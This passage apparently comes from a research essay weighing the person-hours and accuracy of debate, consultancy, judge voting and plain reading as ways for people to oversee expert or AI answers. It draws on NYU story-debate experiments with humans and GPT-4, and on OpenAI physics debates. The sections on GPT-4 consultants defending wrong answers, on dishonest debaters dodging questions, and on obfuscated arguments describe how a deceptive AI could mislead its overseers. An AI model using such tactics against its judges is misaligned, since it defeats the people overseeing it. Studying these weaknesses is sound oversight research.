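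The break-even rule assumes that a team can get more hours whenever they are worth having. Often it can't, and accuracy for a fixed number of hours is then the more useful measure. Suppose a team has 100 questions and 60 person-hours. Running a consultancy on every question takes 50 hours, and the remaining 10 are enough to replace 27 of the consultancies with debates, for an average accuracy of 77.7%. Holding 68 debates, the most that 60 hours allow, and guessing on the other 32 questions gives 77.0%. If the experts are models and only the judge's hours are limited, debates on all 100 questions take 20 hours of the judge's time and accuracy is 85%.

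One can also fix the accuracy and compare how much time each method needs to reach it. In the example, using consultancy for half the questions and debate for the other half reaches 80% accuracy on average in 41 person-minutes per question. The target should be defined as either an average or a minimum for every question, since half the questions in this mixture are answered correctly only 75% of the time.

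### What spare hours can buy

When one method takes less time than another, a fair comparison has to use the hours saved, whether on more questions, more rounds or more judges per question. Answering more questions helps only if there is a backlog, so a team with 100 questions gains nothing from being able to answer 1,800.

People can make the same mistake with extra debate rounds as with the sixth stool test. Suppose the debate in the example has three rounds, and a fourth would take 12 more person-minutes and raise accuracy from 85% to 86%. Measured against guessing, the four-round debate takes 4.0 hours per extra correct answer, which doesn't look much worse than the 3.3 hours for three rounds. But the fourth round alone takes 20 hours per extra correct answer. Letting the judge decide when to stop partly solves this, because the judge can use the fourth round only on questions that are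 still unresolved after three.

Extra judges can vote. If three judges each pick the right answer with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The first term is the chance that all three judges are right, and the second is the chance that exactly two are, which can happen in three ways. The judges can share one transcript, so experts do their work only once. A consultancy with three judges then takes 3 × 10 + 20 = 50 minutes, and its accuracy rises from 75% to 84.4%. Both figures are almost the same as for a debate with one judge. In this example, two more judges are worth about as much as a second expert, provided the judges err independently and do as well from a finished transcript as they would by asking their own questions.

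Under the same assumption, even unassisted judging improves quickly as judges are added. Eleven unassisted judges would reach 75.3% accuracy in 22 person-minutes, less than the 30 that consultancy needs. Reaching 85% would take 27 judges and 54 person-minutes, compared with 52 for a debate.

Researchers who study groups of cooperating models already compare voting with discussion on equal budgets. They use *multi-agent debate* to mean that several copies of a model answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own, without a separate judge. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compared a debate among three agents over three rounds with a majority vote over nine independent answers. Debate beat a single answer on three of the four tasks, but this advantage disappeared against the majority vote. The two methods generated about the same amount of text, but debate processed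 3.4 times as many tokens in total because the agents reread one another's answers in every round.

Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, give each agent a single token limit that covers both reading and writing. Independent votes matched or beat debate in 93% of 980 comparisons. The difference was largest when the limit was tight and nearly vanished when it was loose. By contrast, debate beat a majority vote in *MADIAVE* (2025), which gave each method ten model calls to infer product attributes that a listing only implies. But a call in a debate contains more text to read than a call for a separate answer, so equal numbers of calls don't mean equal computation.

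We can learn little from these results about debate as a method of oversight, because the agents all have the same material. In a hidden-information task, the experts can show the judge passages that no amount of voting among judges would turn up. A researcher who budgets by counting calls or words written will miss the time spent reading them, whether the reader is an agent or a human judge with a long transcript.

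### When judges make the same mistakes

The voting formula assumes that judges err independently, which they may not do if they all read the same misleading quotation. If three judges always give the same answer as each other on a randomly chosen half of the questions, and err independently on the other half, the gain from voting is halved.

| Arrangement | Person-minutes | Accuracy if mistakes are independent | Accuracy if judges act as one on half the questions |
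|---|---|---|---|
| One guess | 2 | 60% | 60% |
| Three guesses | 6 | 64.8% | 62.4% |
| Consultancy, one judge | 30 | 75% | 75% |
| Consultancy, three judges | 50 | 84.4% | 79.7% |
| Debate, one judge | 52 | 85% | 85% |
| Debate, three judges | 76 | 93.9% | 89.5% |

Adding two judges to a consultancy took 3.6 hours per extra correct answer when the judges' mistakes were independent, slightly less than switching to debate. Now that their mistakes are not independent, it takes 7.1 hours, and debate is clearly the better use of time.

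Statisticians summarise shared mistakes by the number of effective votes,

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With ρ = 0 every vote counts in full. As k grows, the number of effective votes can't exceed 1/ρ. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine AI models that had to classify how two sentences relate. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. The majority was right 72% of the time, when judges of the same individual quality voting independently would have reached about 94%. People may do better. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators on the same kinds of tasks were worth between 4 and 5.8 independent ones, which implies correlations of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. That estimate treats the annotators as interchangeable, and classifying sentence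 pairs is quite unlike judging an argument made by someone who may be trying to mislead.

The number of effective votes also doesn't determine how accurate the majority will be. Suppose unassisted judges are right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% of the time on the other half, where the wrong answer is more tempting. Their average is still 60%. Three votes raise accuracy on the easy half to 97.2% and lower it on the hard half to 21.6%, for an average of 59.4%. With 27 votes the average falls to about 51%. The correlation between two judges is 0.375. If judges with the same correlation instead all gave the same answer on a random 37.5% of questions and judged independently on the rest, three votes would raise accuracy to 63%. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) likewise finds with AI judges that the pattern of shared mistakes matters as well as the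 amount.

This is a serious problem for pooled guessing on hidden-information tasks, because experimenters pair the right answer with the most tempting wrong one. The 22-minute panel of eleven guessers should therefore count as competitive with consultancy only after someone has tested it on the actual questions.

### Charging for time in the score

Accuracy is the same whether a judge is 51% or 99% sure of an answer. Michael and colleagues used a scoring rule that accounts for both confidence and time, log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the probability the judge assigns to the correct answer and t is the number of continuations. The logarithmic term is a proper scoring rule, so judges get the best average score by stating what they really believe. Without the penalty of 0.05 per continuation, a judge might get the debaters to quote the entire story, which would close the knowledge gap the experiment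 is meant to test.

Judges can score badly even when they are usually right. A judge who says 50% and stops at once gets log₂(0.5) = −1. Michael and colleagues report an average of −0.89 for debates between people and −1.24 for consultancies with a human consultant, so the average consultancy scored worse than an immediate answer of 50%, even though judges picked the right answer in 74% of consultancies. Without the penalty for four rounds, which is about 0.2, the consultancy average would still be about −1.04, probably because judges were overconfident. A judge who is always 95% sure and is right 74% of the time would average −1.18 before any penalty, because each mistake loses more than 4 points.

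A charge per round only roughly reflects time, but one can charge per minute instead. The formula then has the same form as the net benefit, with the judge's log score in place of correct answers. This change can alter the ranking. Suppose that judges in the invented example are exactly as confident as they should be, so a judge in a debate always says 85%. Their average log scores are then −0.971 for guessing, −0.811 for consultancy and −0.610 for debate. Counting all hours, moving from guessing to consultancy gains 0.0057 points per extra minute, and moving from consultancy to debate gains 0.0092. Because the second step gains more per minute, consultancy is never the best choice. Debate is best if the charge is below about 0.0072 points per person-minute, and guessing is best if it is above.

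Consultancy was best in a narrow range when the measure was accuracy. Under the log score it is no longer best in that range, because the log score gives more credit for going from 75% to 85% than for going from 60% to 75%. Researchers should therefore choose the score based on how the judgements will be used. If someone will act on the judge's stated confidence, for instance by sending doubtful cases for further review, the log score is more suitable.

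### What a fair trial must record

To calculate any of this from an experiment, researchers need each person's active minutes in each session. The time between opening and closing a session doesn't measure this when participants take turns over several days. Software can stop timing after a period without typing or scrolling, but a judge may do neither while thinking, so the report should state how long that period is. Researchers should record the time experts spend reading the source separately from the time they spend writing arguments, because one reading can serve several questions. They should also record training hours, the number of questions and any model's token counts. Recording the judge's probability after every round helps too, because others can then work out what fewer rounds would have achieved.

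The trial should assign questions and judges to methods at random. Otherwise an apparent difference between methods may come from easier stories or more practised judges. Michael and colleagues started collecting debates in February 2023 but developed consultancy only in June, and the group of participants changed over those months. They acknowledge this and checked their results with partial controls, which would have been less important with random assignment from the start. Using each question with every method would remove much of the variation in difficulty from the comparison, but no judge should see the same story twice.

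The number of sessions needed for a comparison of accuracy follows from a standard formula. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, each arm needs about

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

sessions. To tell 84% from 74%, the accuracies that Michael and colleagues found for debates and consultancies between people, this comes to about 256 per arm. At the invented example's rates, that is 350 person-hours. They had 154 debates and 96 consultancies, which by the same approximation gives a little under an even chance of detecting a difference of that size. A 5-point difference, 84% against 79%, would need about 940 sessions per arm.

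The formula assumes that sessions are independent, which they aren't if judges and stories are reused. If each judge handles ten sessions in a single arm, and the correlation between sessions with the same judge is 0.05, the required number of sessions grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45, to about 370 per arm. *Methods for analyzing cost effectiveness data from cluster randomized trials* gives an example for a cost ratio estimated at 154. The 95% interval ran from −162 to 481 when the analysis ignored clustering, and from −257 to 575 when it accounted for clustering.

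Extra votes on the same question also shouldn't be counted as extra questions. Hossain and colleagues had ten AI judges vote on each item and tested whether one system was better than another. In up to 28% of their resampled comparisons, the difference was statistically significant when each vote was treated as a separate observation but not when each item was.

Even a trial with 256 sessions per arm would leave the break-even value very uncertain. With accuracies of 84% and 74%, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 3 to 17 points. If debate takes exactly 22 more minutes, the time per extra correct answer could be anything from 2.2 to 12 hours. Variation in the minutes would widen that interval. A ratio also has no finite mean if the difference in accuracy could be close to zero, so there isn't always a sensible average to report. *Protocol for the New Medicine Service Study*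 therefore specifies bootstrapping, in which researchers randomly draw a new sample from their own sessions, with replacement, recalculate the extra time and extra accuracy, and repeat this thousands of times. They can then report the share of samples in which debate is worth its time at each value of λ.

A trial also has to be larger to show that debate is worth its time than to show that it is more accurate. *Power and sample size calculation for incremental net benefit* examines this problem in cancer trials. In the invented example with λ at 5 hours, debate's net benefit is only 8 minutes per question, while getting a single question right rather than wrong changes the result by 5 hours. Detecting this benefit with 80% power would take about 3,500 sessions per arm, even if every session took exactly the expected time. With λ at 10 hours, about 620 would be enough.

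## Experiments in which people were the debaters

The accuracies of 84% for debate and 74% for consultancy come from sessions that Michael and colleagues ran at New York University between February and August 2023. Nineteen people took turns as experts and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team with at least a year of competitive experience, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal reasoning. People judged every session, including those in which GPT-4 replaced the experts.

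| | Human debate | Human consultancy | GPT-4 debate | GPT-4 consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 96 | 87 | 76 |
| Judge accuracy | 84% | 74% | 78% | 80% |
| Average rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Experts' characters per round | 1,319 | 1,004 | 1,188 | 926 |
| New quotation per round, in characters | 362 | 402 | 127 | 169 |
| Average judge score | −0.89 | −1.24 | −1.20 | −1.16 |

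Debate between people was the only method that beat a coin flip's score of −1 on average.

The 10-point gap between debate and consultancy has a p-value of 0.04, meaning that two equally accurate methods would produce a gap this large about 4% of the time. The reported percentages imply that judges chose the wrong answer in about 24 debates and 25 consultancies. These counts give a 95% interval for the gap of roughly 0 to 21 points, if sessions are treated as independent. Judges could not have reached perfect accuracy, because some questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct. Michael and colleagues estimated the maximum at about 92.5%, using the debaters' ratings of the answer key.

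### Different months, different people

Consultancy began months after debate, and GPT-4 joined only in July, so the judges and their experience differ between methods. By the time regular feedback sessions began, participants had plenty of experience with human debates but were still learning how to handle consultancies, which probably hurt consultancy's results. But the judges in the later consultancy sessions had already spent months on this kind of question, which may have helped. It isn't clear which effect was larger.

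Michael and colleagues controlled for the change in judges by fitting a model that gives each judge a separate level of skill. Debate's advantage over consultancy remained, with a p-value of 0.049. The model's coefficients convert to an accuracy of 86% in debate and 75% in consultancy for a typical judge. They also found no clear sign that the choice of story or question strongly determined the outcome. But the model doesn't adjust for which experts argued, and with a p-value this close to 0.05, a slightly different analysis could have made the result non-significant.

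Judges differed a good deal in accuracy. In the same model, a judge one standard deviation above average is right in about 90% of debates, and a judge one standard deviation below is right in about 79% (again calculated from the coefficients). The two best judges together judged 36 debates and got them all right. Some of that may be luck, since a judge who is right 84% of the time has about a 4% chance of getting 18 in a row. Still, choosing better judges might raise accuracy by several percentage points without adding time per question, though finding them would take time.

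### How much shorter the debates were

Michael and colleagues describe debates as 68% of the length of consultancies, which matches the ratio of rounds, 2.7 to 4.0. But debaters used more of their allowance in each round than consultants did. Multiplying rounds by characters per round gives about 3,560 characters of expert text for a debate and 4,020 for a consultancy, so by this measure the debate is 89% as long.

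The difference comes entirely from quotations. By the same multiplication, debaters quoted about 980 characters of the story per session and consultants about 1,610. Without the quotations, debates were about 7% longer than consultancies. Michael and colleagues suggest that consultants quote more because nobody is there to challenge their claims, so the judge has little reason to believe anything without evidence. In a debate, a claim gains some credibility when the opponent fails to refute it.

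These lengths are products of averages, so they would be off if experts wrote more or less per round in long sessions than in short ones. The same method gives 61% for the ratio of quoted text, which agrees with the ratio Michael and colleagues report. It also reproduces their figures for how much of the story the judge saw, 3.5% in debates and 5.8% in consultancies. Readers can check the exact lengths in the data that Michael, Rein and Bowman (2023) deposited in the university's archive. If the files include a time stamp for each turn, they could also help readers estimate hours for sessions held nearly in real time.

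The number of rounds is a reasonable guide to the judge's time, because the judge has to think and reply after every round. The amount of text is a better guide to the time experts spend writing. Neither helps estimate the time experts spend reading the story, which twice as many people have to do in debate as in consultancy.

### An estimate in person-hours

The estimates below convert these figures into hours using assumed speeds. At 5.5 characters per word, the expert text is about 650 words per debate and 730 per consultancy. At the fast pace, experts produce 30 words a minute, including the time spent finding quotations, while the judge reads 250 words a minute and spends two minutes per round thinking and replying. At the slow pace, experts produce 10 words a minute, and the judge reads 100 words a minute and spends five minutes per round.

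The experts' reading time also depends on how many questions share a story, and each story had 2.9 debates on average. In the "shared" rows, each expert reads the story in 20 minutes and uses that reading for three sessions. In the "unshared" rows, each expert reads for 40 minutes and uses that reading for one session. The last column divides the extra time for debate by the 10-point gain in accuracy.

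| Assumptions | Debate | Consultancy | Extra person-hours per extra correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast pace, shared reading | 43 min | 42 min | 0.2 |
| Slow pace, shared reading | 98 min | 107 min | None, debate takes less time |
| Fast pace, unshared reading | 110 min | 75 min | 5.7 |
| Slow pace, unshared reading | 165 min | 140 min | 4.1 |

The totals leave out waiting, training, feedback forms, and the 3 to 7 minutes that debaters would need to read each other's speeches.

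The judge spends an estimated 8 to 20 minutes on a debate and 11 to 27 on a consultancy. Debate is more accurate and, if only the judge's time counts, about a quarter quicker. The saving may be larger, because the estimate assumes that a round takes as much thought in a debate as in a consultancy. The judges said that consultancies felt considerably harder because they couldn't tell whether the consultant was lying or hiding something.

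If all hours count, debate keeps its advantage only when the experts' reading is spread over several questions or when an extra correct answer is worth several hours. The source must also be short enough to read in one sitting. If it took ten hours to read and there were only one question to settle, debate would need about 100 more person-hours per extra correct answer, unless the experts already knew the material. All of these ratios are also uncertain because the 10-point gap is uncertain.

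### When judges stopped too soon

In a quarter of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after a single round, before either debater could rebut the other. In another 8%, the judge switched to the other answer and immediately ended the debate, so nobody could challenge the new reasoning. Both mistakes were less common in consultancy. The team suspects that judges wanted to avoid the effort of another round as well as the 0.05-point penalty.

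Debaters may be no better than judges at deciding when to stop. In the pilots, Michael and colleagues tried debates without input from the judge, which ended when both debaters agreed to stop. These also often ended too early, because the honest debater overestimated how convincing their case already was. Judges sometimes still had basic confusions that nobody had addressed.

The team suggests requiring at least one more round after the first and after any switch. If this had corrected every premature decision, accuracy would have risen to about 90%. At the speeds assumed above, a round of debate takes 11 to 31 person-minutes. Adding one to every debate would take 3.5 to 10 person-hours per extra correct answer, even if it corrected every premature decision. Adding it only where the judge was about to stop early would take less time, but would also prolong debates in which a quick decision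 was right.

More effort from the experts might also help, depending on which expert it comes from. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong (about 11), the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong (about 13), the judge couldn't get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. An extra hour of preparation would help an honest debater find the missing evidence, but it would also make a dishonest consultant better at hiding it. Dishonest debaters would improve with preparation too, so Michael and colleagues call for more experiments on how debate changes with skill.

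### GPT-4 in the experts' place

GPT-4 received the story, the rules and two worked examples from the human sessions, and argued under the same character limits per round. The judges did about equally well with its debates (78%) and its consultancies (80%). Neither result differed significantly from either human result.

GPT-4 argued poorly in both roles. It gave less than half as much new quotation per round as people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates had already appeared, compared with 3% for human debaters. Judges rated it 1.6 out of 5 for engaging with its opponent's arguments, against 2.5 for people. It was especially bad at deceiving judges. Human consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time when they defended the wrong answer, but judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer. They were right only 74% of the time when it defended the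 right one. Michael and colleagues suspect that catching GPT-4 in a clumsy lie showed judges that its answer was wrong, whereas judges of an honest consultant never got such a clear signal.

The team concludes that more skilled experts make debate better and consultancy worse. When students replaced GPT-4 as the experts, accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debate and fell from 80% to 74% in consultancy. Together, these changes are a 12-point shift in favour of debate, but the 95% interval runs from about −4 to 28 points (calculated from the reported accuracies). The error analysis makes the pattern plausible, but these sessions alone don't establish it. Students and GPT-4 also differed in more than skill. GPT-4's training to be helpful and honest may have made it worse at deception than an equally able model could be.

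The GPT-4 sessions take few person-hours for the accuracy they give, because no person has to read the story. At the speeds assumed above, the judge needs 11 to 27 minutes for a debate and 11 to 28 for a consultancy. A debate between people is 4 points more accurate than a GPT-4 consultancy, but takes at least 13 more person-hours per extra correct answer. The GPT-4 results come from one 2023 model. If a model better at deceiving judges had argued for the wrong answers, the judges might have done no better than they did with the students.

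### Three consultancies instead of one debate

An organiser who doesn't want to recruit opposing experts could run several consultancies on the same question and take a majority vote of the judges. If three judges each have a different consultant and their errors are independent, the vote would raise accuracy from 74% to about 83%, almost the same as in a debate.

The independence assumption fails if all three judges talk to the same consultant, who defends the same answer each time. When the consultant defends the wrong answer, each judge is right 60% of the time, and a majority of three is right 65% of the time. If consultants defend the right answer half the time, the overall accuracy of 74% implies that each judge is right about 88% of the time in those cases, and the majority is right 96% of the time. Averaging the two cases gives about 80%, so voting adds 6 points instead of the 9 it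 would add if the judges' errors were independent. If an organiser used three consultants and made sure that each answer had at least one advocate, the same calculation gives 84%.

The table compares the hours, with ranges covering the four sets of assumptions used above. The variant that takes the fewest hours has one judge question a consultant, then two others read the finished transcript and vote.

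| Arrangement | Accuracy | Judge minutes | All person-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One debate | 84% | 8–20 | 43–165 |
| One consultancy | 74% | 11–27 | 42–140 |
| Three consultancies, three consultants | 83% | 33–82 | 126–421 |
| Three consultancies, one consultant | 80% | 33–82 | 112–341 |
| One consultancy, two more judges read the transcript | 80% at best | 21–52 | 52–165 |
| One GPT-4 consultancy | 80% | 11–28 | 11–28 |
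| Three GPT-4 consultancies | 90% | 34–84 | 34–84 |

With human experts, three separate consultancies are a poor substitute for a debate. They take four times as much judge time and, for any one set of assumptions, between two and just over three times as many person-hours in total. If the judges share one transcript, the total is close to that of a debate, and lower when the experts write quickly but need a long time to read the story. Sharing a transcript probably achieves less than 80%, though, because the two additional judges see the same selected quotations and can't ask for others.

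Three GPT-4 consultancies look better than a debate between people on both accuracy and total time. Even if GPT-4 defends the same answer all three times, the calculated accuracy is 89%. The calculation is also too optimistic because voting doesn't correct errors caused by a wrong answer key and may not correct those caused by an ambiguous question. The same applies to the figures for human consultants. Nobody in the experiment voted, so every figure for three judges is a prediction from the accuracy of single judges.

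If only the judge's time counts, debate between people is still the best choice in the table. No other arrangement takes less of that time, and only the three GPT-4 consultancies, which take about four times as much, may be more accurate.

### Physics questions and the limits of judge time

Results on stories may not carry over to subjects in which the judge can read all the evidence and still not understand it. In *Writeup* (2020), Barnes, Christiano and colleagues described debates they had run on such a subject at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. They had also tried hiding a text from the judge, but settled on questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but a good grasp of concepts. One puzzle is to work out what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts.

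Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, taking at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. The later debates on stories would have missed the accuracy target, and by the estimates above, many would have exceeded the time limit. They chose the threshold partly because they wanted honesty to have a clear advantage, and partly because checking it is quicker than comparing debate statistically with a baseline. They had originally planned to include a baseline close to consultancy, in which judges read one explanation of either the right or the wrong answer. They dropped it, so their work gives no accuracy gain to compare with the 10 points.

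The first judges were online workers, who tended to rush. Later judges were very capable and motivated, and could question the debaters. The debates were still unreliable, even when these judges spent about an hour on them, because the dishonest debater could avoid questions, pretend not to understand them and steer the discussion away from weak points.

Ambiguous words made this easier. In one debate, the dishonest side argued that an iceberg sinks lower when its air escapes, so its displacement increases and the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but this doesn't show that the water spills. If it means the ice and the air together, the displacement doesn't increase. The debater could switch between the two meanings depending on which step was attacked, and the switch was hard to explain to a judge in a few hundred characters.

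Barnes and colleagues responded by adding structure. Each debater supports a claim with two to four smaller claims, the opponent objects to some of them, and the next round deals with a single disputed objection. The judge decides the whole debate based on the last, narrow dispute. A debater can also cross-examine an earlier copy of the opponent, who hasn't seen the later arguments, and show the judge any contradiction.

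Cross-examination happens outside the main debate, so it takes almost none of the judge's time, but it may take a lot of the experts' time. People can't be copied, so one proposed substitute gives each side two debaters, one of whom leaves the room and later answers questions from the point in the debate at which they left. Another has the debaters replay part of the debate whenever an answer has changed. With two-person teams, four people would have to study the material for every question. In the estimates above, with 40 minutes of reading for a single session, the two extra people's reading alone would add 80 person-minutes per debate. Barnes and colleagues found cross-examination promising in several examples but had not tested the team version.

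The structure also requires the honest debater to know where the opponent's argument goes wrong. Barnes had trouble with this when she played both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. She knew that, without friction, the water had to squirt equally far from both, since otherwise you could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also use Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe would squirt farther. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but couldn't say which step was at fault.

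This is the obfuscated arguments problem introduced earlier, and Barnes and colleagues illustrate it with a counting dispute much like the one about primes. Suppose the debaters can count small ranges exactly but can only estimate large ones. The dishonest debater overstates a large total and spreads the excess evenly over the range. At each split, the honest debater has to guess which half to challenge, and about half of the remaining errors are in the other half. Halving 1,000 errors 20 times leaves about a 1 in 1,000 chance that the debate ends on an error. With exact counts, as in the primes example, the honest debater would find an error every time, and the judge would do the same amount of work.

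In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater could often make arguments of this kind, and that they had no fix. A later theoretical essay, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, explains why the problem is hard to avoid. An AI's own reasoning may be short, while the version a person could check step by step is too long for the AI to write out. A protocol then has to break the problem into parts and follow only a few of them, and the flaw may be in a part that neither debater knows to choose.

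Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments a significant problem in their story debates. Their debaters could quote the text and answer the judge's questions, and the disputes depended on passages that a careful reader could find. The person-hours estimated above therefore apply to questions that a few quotations can settle. For questions like those about the pipes, an hour of a good judge's time was sometimes not enough, and the experts would have needed to understand the physics better before more judging could help.

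## What unassisted people achieve with more time or more votes

None of the sessions at New York University had people judging alone, so the 84% accuracy of debates between people still needs an unassisted baseline. In several available baselines, a judge may see only the question and the answers, look briefly at the source, or read it for as long as they like. For these stories, judges can infer almost nothing from the question alone. Michael and colleagues report that the judge's starting probability was between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates.

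Debate is 34 percentage points more accurate than a 50% baseline. At 43 to 165 person-minutes per debate, that works out to 2.1 to 8.1 person-hours per extra correct answer. People who skim such stories for about a minute are right roughly 68% of the time, so debate's gain over them is about half as large, although the questions weren't the same. Debate may have no gain at all over people who read the whole story. The choice of baseline can therefore determine the result of an equal-cost comparison.

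### A 45-second look and a full reading

*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), the dataset behind these experiments, contains results for both quick and careful readers. For each passage, two writers each wrote ten questions with four possible answers. Five online workers then tried each question with 45 seconds of access to the text, enough to skim or search for a keyword. Other workers read the whole passage without a time limit and answered all 20 questions, along with three follow-ups about the quality of each one. Half of the questions in the final dataset are labelled hard, meaning that most of the quick readers got them wrong.

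The table combines their accuracy figures with times and pay per question, calculated from their averages for a whole task.

| | 45-second look | Untimed reading |
|---|---|---|
| One reader's time | 1.1–1.2 min | 2.5–3 min |
| One reader's pay | $0.33 | $0.73 |
| One reader's accuracy | 48% | 91% |
| Several readers' accuracy | 50% (at least three of five right) | 93.5% (majority of three) |
| Several readers' total time | 5.5–6 min | 7.5–9 min |
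| Several readers' total pay | $1.64 | $2.19 |

The 91% is slightly flattering, because those readers' own votes helped determine which answer counted as correct. The 93.5% comes from new readers.

Spending a third more to use three careful, untimed readers instead of five quick ones raised accuracy from 50% to 93.5%. Voting helped the quick readers little because each was right less than half the time, so there was no reason to expect a majority of them to be right more often. With four answers to choose from, taking the most popular one would have been somewhat more accurate than requiring three votes out of five. The untimed readers needed little time per question because they read each passage once for 20 questions.

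On the hard questions, the majority of three untimed readers was right 89.1% of the time. Later papers quote this as the accuracy of untimed readers, but a single reader probably does a little worse. If the readers erred independently, and those who missed a question always chose the same wrong answer, each would have been right about 80% of the time. If they tended to err on the same questions, the figure for one reader would be closer to 89%.

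Practice also helped the quick readers. Their average accuracy rose from 39.5% in the first round of data collection to 58.4% in the last with no extra time per question, probably because they got better at searching. Comparing debate judges who have trained for weeks with first-time quick readers would therefore overstate the benefit of debate, because some of the difference would come from practice.

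### Reading the story instead of debating it

The stories that Michael and colleagues used take about 20 minutes to read at the 250 words a minute assumed earlier, or 40 minutes at half that speed. Pang and colleagues' workers needed 50 to 60 minutes for a passage, which fits the faster speed because it leaves 1.5 to 2 minutes for each question and its follow-ups.

The next table compares reading the story with the earlier estimates for debates between people. Judges and experts have the same reading times, and a judge who has read the story has another 2 to 5 minutes to choose an answer.

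| | Judge reads the story | Judge's time in a debate | Everyone's time in a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-minute reading, used for three questions | 9–12 min | 8–20 min | 43–98 min |
| 40-minute reading, used for one question | 42–45 min | 8–20 min | 110–165 min |

If everyone's hours count, reading takes between an eighth and two fifths as long as a debate and is probably at least as accurate. Michael and colleagues kept only questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly, so a new reader should do better on them than on hard questions in general, though faulty questions limit accuracy to about 92.5%. If only the judge's time counts, debate is clearly better when there is one question per story. With three questions per story, the judge would spend about as long on the debates as on reading and answering.

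The reply is again that the story stands in for something the judge couldn't learn in any practical amount of time. Michael and colleagues find it promising that debaters needed to quote so little of the story, because a judge might then be able to decide questions about a body of knowledge far too large to read.

That reply is reasonable, but a longer source doesn't by itself make debate cheaper, because two experts have to read it instead of one judge. Let R be the time it takes to read the source, m the number of questions over which each expert spreads that reading, D the rest of the time a debate takes, and a the time a reader needs to answer. Debate takes fewer person-hours if

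R(1 − 2/m) > D − a

This never holds with one or two questions per reading, however long the source is. With three, the source has to take at least 83 minutes to read at the fast pace assumed earlier, or at least four hours at the slow pace. With 20, the thresholds fall to 31 and 89 minutes. These results assume that the judge needs the source for only one question. A judge who could also spread one reading over m questions would always take less time than the debate.

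Counting total hours, then, debate is worthwhile only when the experts already know the material or use it often, and the judges either don't or couldn't understand it however long they read. Specialists advising an outsider fit this description, and so might AI models advising a person. It is less certain that a few quotations would still be enough in these cases, because, as Michael and colleagues point out, some knowledge, such as intuition built up from many examples, may not reduce to short pieces of evidence.

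### Adding arguments to a quick look

Two experiments tested whether arguments help a judge who can briefly look at the source. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 freelance writers to read passages from the same dataset. For each question, one writer argued for the right answer and another for a tempting wrong one, without seeing each other's arguments. Each argument was at most 500 characters long, with one to three excerpts from the text.

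The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds with the full passage for each question. Some also saw the writers' excerpts, and others saw both the excerpts and the arguments. Three workers judged each question under each condition. The accuracies below are ranges across three groups of questions, which differ in how the team picked the wrong answer.

| Available for 90 seconds | Accuracy | Median time used |
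|---|---|---|
| Passage | 62.5–70.2% | 69 seconds |
| Passage and excerpts | 72.3–74.0% | 54 seconds |
| Passage, excerpts and arguments | 67.7–71.7% | 57 seconds |

The excerpts made judges faster and more accurate. Adding the arguments lowered accuracy slightly in all three groups. In a survey, 21 of 91 workers said they had ignored the arguments, some from the start and others after finding them too misleading.

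Even the excerpts look less useful once the writers' effort is counted. Each writer took about an hour per passage to write an average of 14.2 arguments. Together, the two sides took 8.5 minutes and earned $3.58 per question, while a judge earned about 43 cents. With one judge per question, most of the money and time went into preparing the judge's reading material. If only the excerpts helped, it would be cheaper to have the writers pick excerpts and skip the arguments.

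Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments had failed because neither side answered the other. They tested this in a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), in which new writers wrote counterarguments to the existing ones. They also recruited more carefully, choosing 32 judges from 144 applicants and keeping the better half after a pilot. Each judge had up to five minutes to make a first judgement, then up to five more after seeing the second round of material, and could consult the passage both times.

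Judges could also abstain. This paid off when they were less than 60% sure under one bonus scheme, or less than 75% sure under a stricter one. The table shows the results after the second round. Its last column is calculated without the abstentions.

| Bonus scheme | Judges saw | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right when they answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Passage and excerpts | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81% |
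| 60% | The same, with arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 78% |
| 75% | Passage and excerpts | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83% |
| 75% | The same, with arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 83% |

None of the differences between judging with and without arguments was statistically significant. This probably wasn't because the arguments were badly written. When team members rated a sample of the arguments and counter-arguments out of 10, every type averaged above 7, and at least 85% of the counter-arguments clearly responded to the argument they attacked.

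The counter-arguments took about another 10 writer-minutes per question, assuming 12 questions per passage. Pilot judges needed around 4 minutes in total, based on the median times for reading the arguments, the counter-arguments and then the passage. A two-turn debate therefore took about 22 person-minutes, as long as one person needs to read a 5,000-word story and answer a single question at the fast pace. That reader would probably have been more accurate. In this setting, debate does worse than a full reading when total hours are counted, and worse than excerpts alone however the time is counted.

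### Why debate helped in one setting and not the other

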